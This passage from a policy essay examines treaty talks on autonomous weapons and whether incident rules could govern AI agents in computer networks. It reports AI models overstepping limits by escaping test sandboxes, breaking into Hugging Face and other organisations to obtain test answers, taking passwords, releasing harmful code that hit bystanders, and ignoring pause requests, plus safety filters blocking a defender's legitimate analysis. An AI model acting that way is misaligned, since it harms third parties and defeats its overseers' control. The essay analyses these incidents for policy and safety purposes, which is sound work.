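Many governments want a treaty on the weapons themselves. They have pursued it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

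The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without a commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it pessimistically.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened overnight. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol". By about two in the morning the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules,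 and concludes that states serious about a treaty must now look for it elsewhere.

### Rules of conduct or a ban?

Shugart thinks a ban on autonomous weapons has little chance. Weapons that choose their own targets are already in service, such as Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then attacks it. Autonomy depends mostly on software, so an outsider can hardly tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one. And in a war between the United States and China, each side would jam the other's communication links, so he expects both to drop any promise not to use weapons that work without those links. On this view, diplomats should work on rules for how the machines behave instead of a ban.

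Verification is harder for a ban than for rules of conduct, because a ban depends on a fact about the drone that nobody can see from outside. Inspectors can sometimes establish that fact later, as Ukrainian investigators believe they have done from the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. Such evidence comes too late to prevent an attack, but it could support sanctions or a prosecution.

Supporters of a ban also want to protect civilians. Løvold reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that delay puts civilians at risk. An incidents agreement instead deals with encounters between two states' forces. It would not have helped the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone had no rival craft to keep clear of.

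## Would such rules work for software agents in computer networks?

Suppose Red, besides flying its aircraft over the strait, sends a software agent into the network of the naval base that supplies Blue's ship. The agent logs in with a stolen password, copies documents and looks for other machines it can reach. Blue's defending agent detects unusual activity on a supply officer's account at three in the morning. It could keep watching, lock the account, cut off part of the network, or attack the computer that the intruder seems to be using. Each agent can make hundreds of moves before anyone at the base wakes up.

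A similar case occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system broke into part of its network, and the company detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. Its analysis agents went through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which would usually take days. The countermeasures the company lists, such as rebuilding machines and replacing passwords, all concerned its own systems.

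### What changes from the sea

Unlike Red's aircraft, an intruder in a network has no visible position, and it may have been there for weeks. The defender sees an account and an address, but the intruder may have stolen both. Harm also spreads more easily, because organisations share software and suppliers. In 2017 NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine, reached companies around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage.

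Spying is also much harder to distinguish from preparation for an attack, because a spy and a saboteur need the same access. Suppose one in ten of Red's intrusions into Blue's naval networks leads to an attack, and these look identical to the rest until the last few seconds before the attack. When Blue's agent detects an intrusion, the chance that an attack will follow is 10 per cent, and watching for longer doesn't improve that estimate until those last few seconds.

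The formula for firing first, W / (W + D), also gives the threshold for counter-attacking. If Blue would lose 200 drones through a mistaken counter-attack (W) and 3,000 through the loss of the network (D), the threshold is about 6 per cent, and Blue's agent should counter-attack even when the intruder is probably only spying. But the agent can also remove the intruder without touching anyone else's computers. If removal alone prevents 95 per cent of the harm, a counter-attack would save only another 150 drones, and the threshold rises to 57 per cent. A defender therefore loses less by holding back in a network than at sea, provided it can find every part of the intruder.

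### The agents that left their tests

The American AI company OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face while it was testing their hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get it, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and went there to get them.

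OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

| | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
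|---|---|---|
| First entry | 11 July (Hugging Face) | April |
| Victim notices | By 16 July | Two of the three had not noticed; Anthropic had yet to reach the third |
| Owner finds out | 19–20 July | 23–24 July |
| Owner tells the victim | By 21 July | 27 July (two reached) |

Going by the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the owner linked the intrusion to its source after nine days. In Anthropic's earliest case, the delay was about three months or more.

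Hugging Face had treated the intrusion as a deliberate attack and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know which model the intruder used, and suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an open model without restrictions. Both guesses assume that somebody chose to attack. That was a natural assumption. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* points out that people who hear of a cyberattack think of states and hacker groups before they think of a company.

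OpenAI could have found out sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The article adds that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports further cases that OpenAI and Britain's AI security institute disclosed in August, including one in which an agent faked identities to plant malware.

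One Claude model also hurt bystanders by releasing harmful code that it took to be part of the exercise. Within about an hour, 15 real systems ran the code, including one that belonged to a security company the model had no information about.

### How could a state tell an accident from an attack?

If the victim had been a defence ministry, what the agents took would have been confusing evidence of their purpose. No spy needs the answers to a hacking test, but the agents also took passwords and copied private code, as a spy would. The lack of damage would not have ruled out sabotage, because a saboteur does no damage while preparing. Tracing the connection could have led to an innocent party, since OpenAI's models used accounts on four other services during the intrusion, one of them as a relay.

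An early confession with matching records is better evidence. OpenAI had its agents' written reasoning, and Hugging Face had its own log. If an owner that hasn't seen the victim's log describes what its agents did and when, and the log matches, the agents were almost certainly its own. The match doesn't prove that the incident was an accident, because a government could hide an operation inside a company's test. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour. A state is unlikely to give a rival's investigators similar access.

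Even an honest denial would have been unreliable. If a foreign government had asked on 17 July whether the agents came from an American laboratory, OpenAI could have said no in good faith and been wrong.

Even a full explanation can be hard to get across. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) called the cases "self-directed cyberattacks", although Anthropic had said that none of its models deliberately tried to escape. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the OpenAI case more mildly, as a failure that a complicated system makes almost unavoidable.

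### Cyberattacks have seldom led to war

Researchers have found very few cases in which one state's cyberattack led another to use force. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they take a long time to prepare, their effects are often limited, and they are secret enough for a government to ignore. No state treated NotPetya as a reason for war. In 2019 the United States used cyberattacks on Iran as a milder alternative to an air strike.

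In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack on the United States than for an attack that did the same harm by other means. This suggests that the public also sees a limit between computers and bombs that does not depend on the damage. States that have answered hacking with force have mostly done so during a fight already under way, as when Israel bombed a building in Gaza in 2019 that it said Hamas hackers were using.

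All of this evidence concerns people who had time to decide, and automation weakens some of the conditions it depended on. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had Claude do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a hacking campaign. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write in *When AI Agents Attack* that this reduced months of skilled labour to days. Working at that speed allows more operations, which creates more chances to hit the wrong system.

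Automatic retaliation adds a way for a conflict to spread. Suppose each counter-attack disrupts three networks whose only involvement was that the intruder used one of their computers, and half of those networks have agents that retaliate in the same way. Each round then has 1.5 times as many counter-attacks as the one before, so if the first round has one, the tenth has about 38. These numbers are invented, but counter-attacks would increase from round to round whenever each one triggers more than one other on average.

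A spiral like this could do a lot of damage to computers, but someone would still have to order the first missile strike. The evidence that leaders are reluctant to order one seems fairly strong for attacks on companies and public services. It is much weaker for an intrusion into missile-warning or nuclear command systems during a crisis, because leaders may have only minutes to find out what the intrusion means. These systems also share networks with ordinary military systems, so an agent could enter them by mistake.

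### Norms and hotlines that already exist

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and added five more in 2016. Members offer to share information about threats, name officials for others to contact, and consult each other when an incident might cause political or military tension. The OSCE tests whether the contacts answer. There is little public evidence that governments have used them to calm a serious crisis, though governments might keep a successful case quiet.

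In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states. These include not damaging each other's critical infrastructure, not attacking computer emergency response teams, and considering the wider context before assigning blame. Five months later, Russian military hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine. Under another norm, states should not "knowingly" let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. This norm hardly applies to an escaped agent, because a government cannot knowingly allow something that even the agent's owner has not noticed.

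The United States and Russia set up their own links in 2013. Their computer emergency teams were to exchange technical signs of threats, and the nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock, were to pass on questions about cyber incidents. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* records that the two governments suspended the related working group after the Ukraine crisis began.

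In October 2016 President Obama warned Russia against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters says he used the hotline set up in 1963, while press accounts at the time said he used the newer cyber channel. The warning concerned a deliberate campaign, so it is weak evidence of how well the link he used would handle an accident. In November 2024 the Kremlin said that its hotline with Washington was not in use.

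### Keeping agents inside their own networks

A ban on automatic counter-attacks outside one's own network would transfer best. Blue's agent can check each action against a list of machines Blue owns, much as the ship can check whether its own radar is off, without identifying the intruder. A person could still approve action elsewhere. The rule reduces the multiplier in the spreading example to zero, but the intruder keeps its base and can try again.

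American policy is moving in another direction. The Trump administration's March 2026 cyber strategy promotes using AI agents both to defend networks and to disrupt attackers. Csernatoni and Pawlak think it reflects a wider willingness to use offensive operations routinely.

The ban should depend on where an agent acts, not on whether its work looks like hacking. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use an open Chinese model on its own machines. As far as Hugging Face could tell, the intruder had no such limits.

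Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems is harder, because an agent has to know what it has entered. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model noticed that it might be on the real internet but decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An older model carried on after recognising that it had reached a real company, while a newer one stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

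A list of permitted targets would be safer than a list of forbidden ones. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly explained which systems were part of the test. A filter outside the model could enforce the list even if the model misjudged where it was. With a list of permitted targets, a government also wouldn't have to tell its rivals which of its networks matter most.

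### Names, stop signals and notices

Agent identifiers would help most with agents that have no reason to conceal who runs them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agent accounts. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals for cryptographic identities, which other programs could verify, and for logs of what each agent did. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), likewise proposed tying an agent's actions to a person or company responsible for it. Such tools could distinguish Blue's own maintenance agents from unknown ones, but a spying agent would not identify itself as one.

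A sealed tag might suit spies better. This is a string of characters that the agent leaves behind and that means nothing until its owner reveals a secret key. After an accident, the owner could reveal the key to prove that the agent was its own. States that value deniability would have little reason to use such tags, except perhaps on agents that could do great harm if they escaped control.

Stop signals have worked on simpler programs. In 2017 a security researcher stopped the spread of WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded money, by triggering a switch in its code. But if any victim could stop Red's agents, Red would not install the switch. If only Red can send the signal, Blue has to reach somebody in Red's government. The agents also need proof of who sent the signal. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one of OpenAI's agents asked the others to hold while it prepared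 its next step, and they waited, but some agents ignored other requests to pause. None of these messages came from a person with authority over the agents.

An incident notice requires less of the software and has a good precedent in a 1971 US-Soviet agreement. Under that agreement, each side must immediately tell the other about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. If the United States and China made a similar promise about escaped agents, they could send the notices through the channel for AI incidents that they agreed to set up in September 2026.

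Governments would first have to make companies report incidents to them. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose its incident. Csernatoni and Pawlak want shared European channels for reporting odd behaviour by agents and a way to suspend agents whose behaviour changes.

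The owner should send a notice before it is certain, since OpenAI was not certain until the ninth day. It could first report only that some agents have escaped and may have entered other networks, and send records later. Governments may hesitate to send such a notice to a rival, because they would be admitting a weakness and might be blamed for intrusions that somebody else committed.
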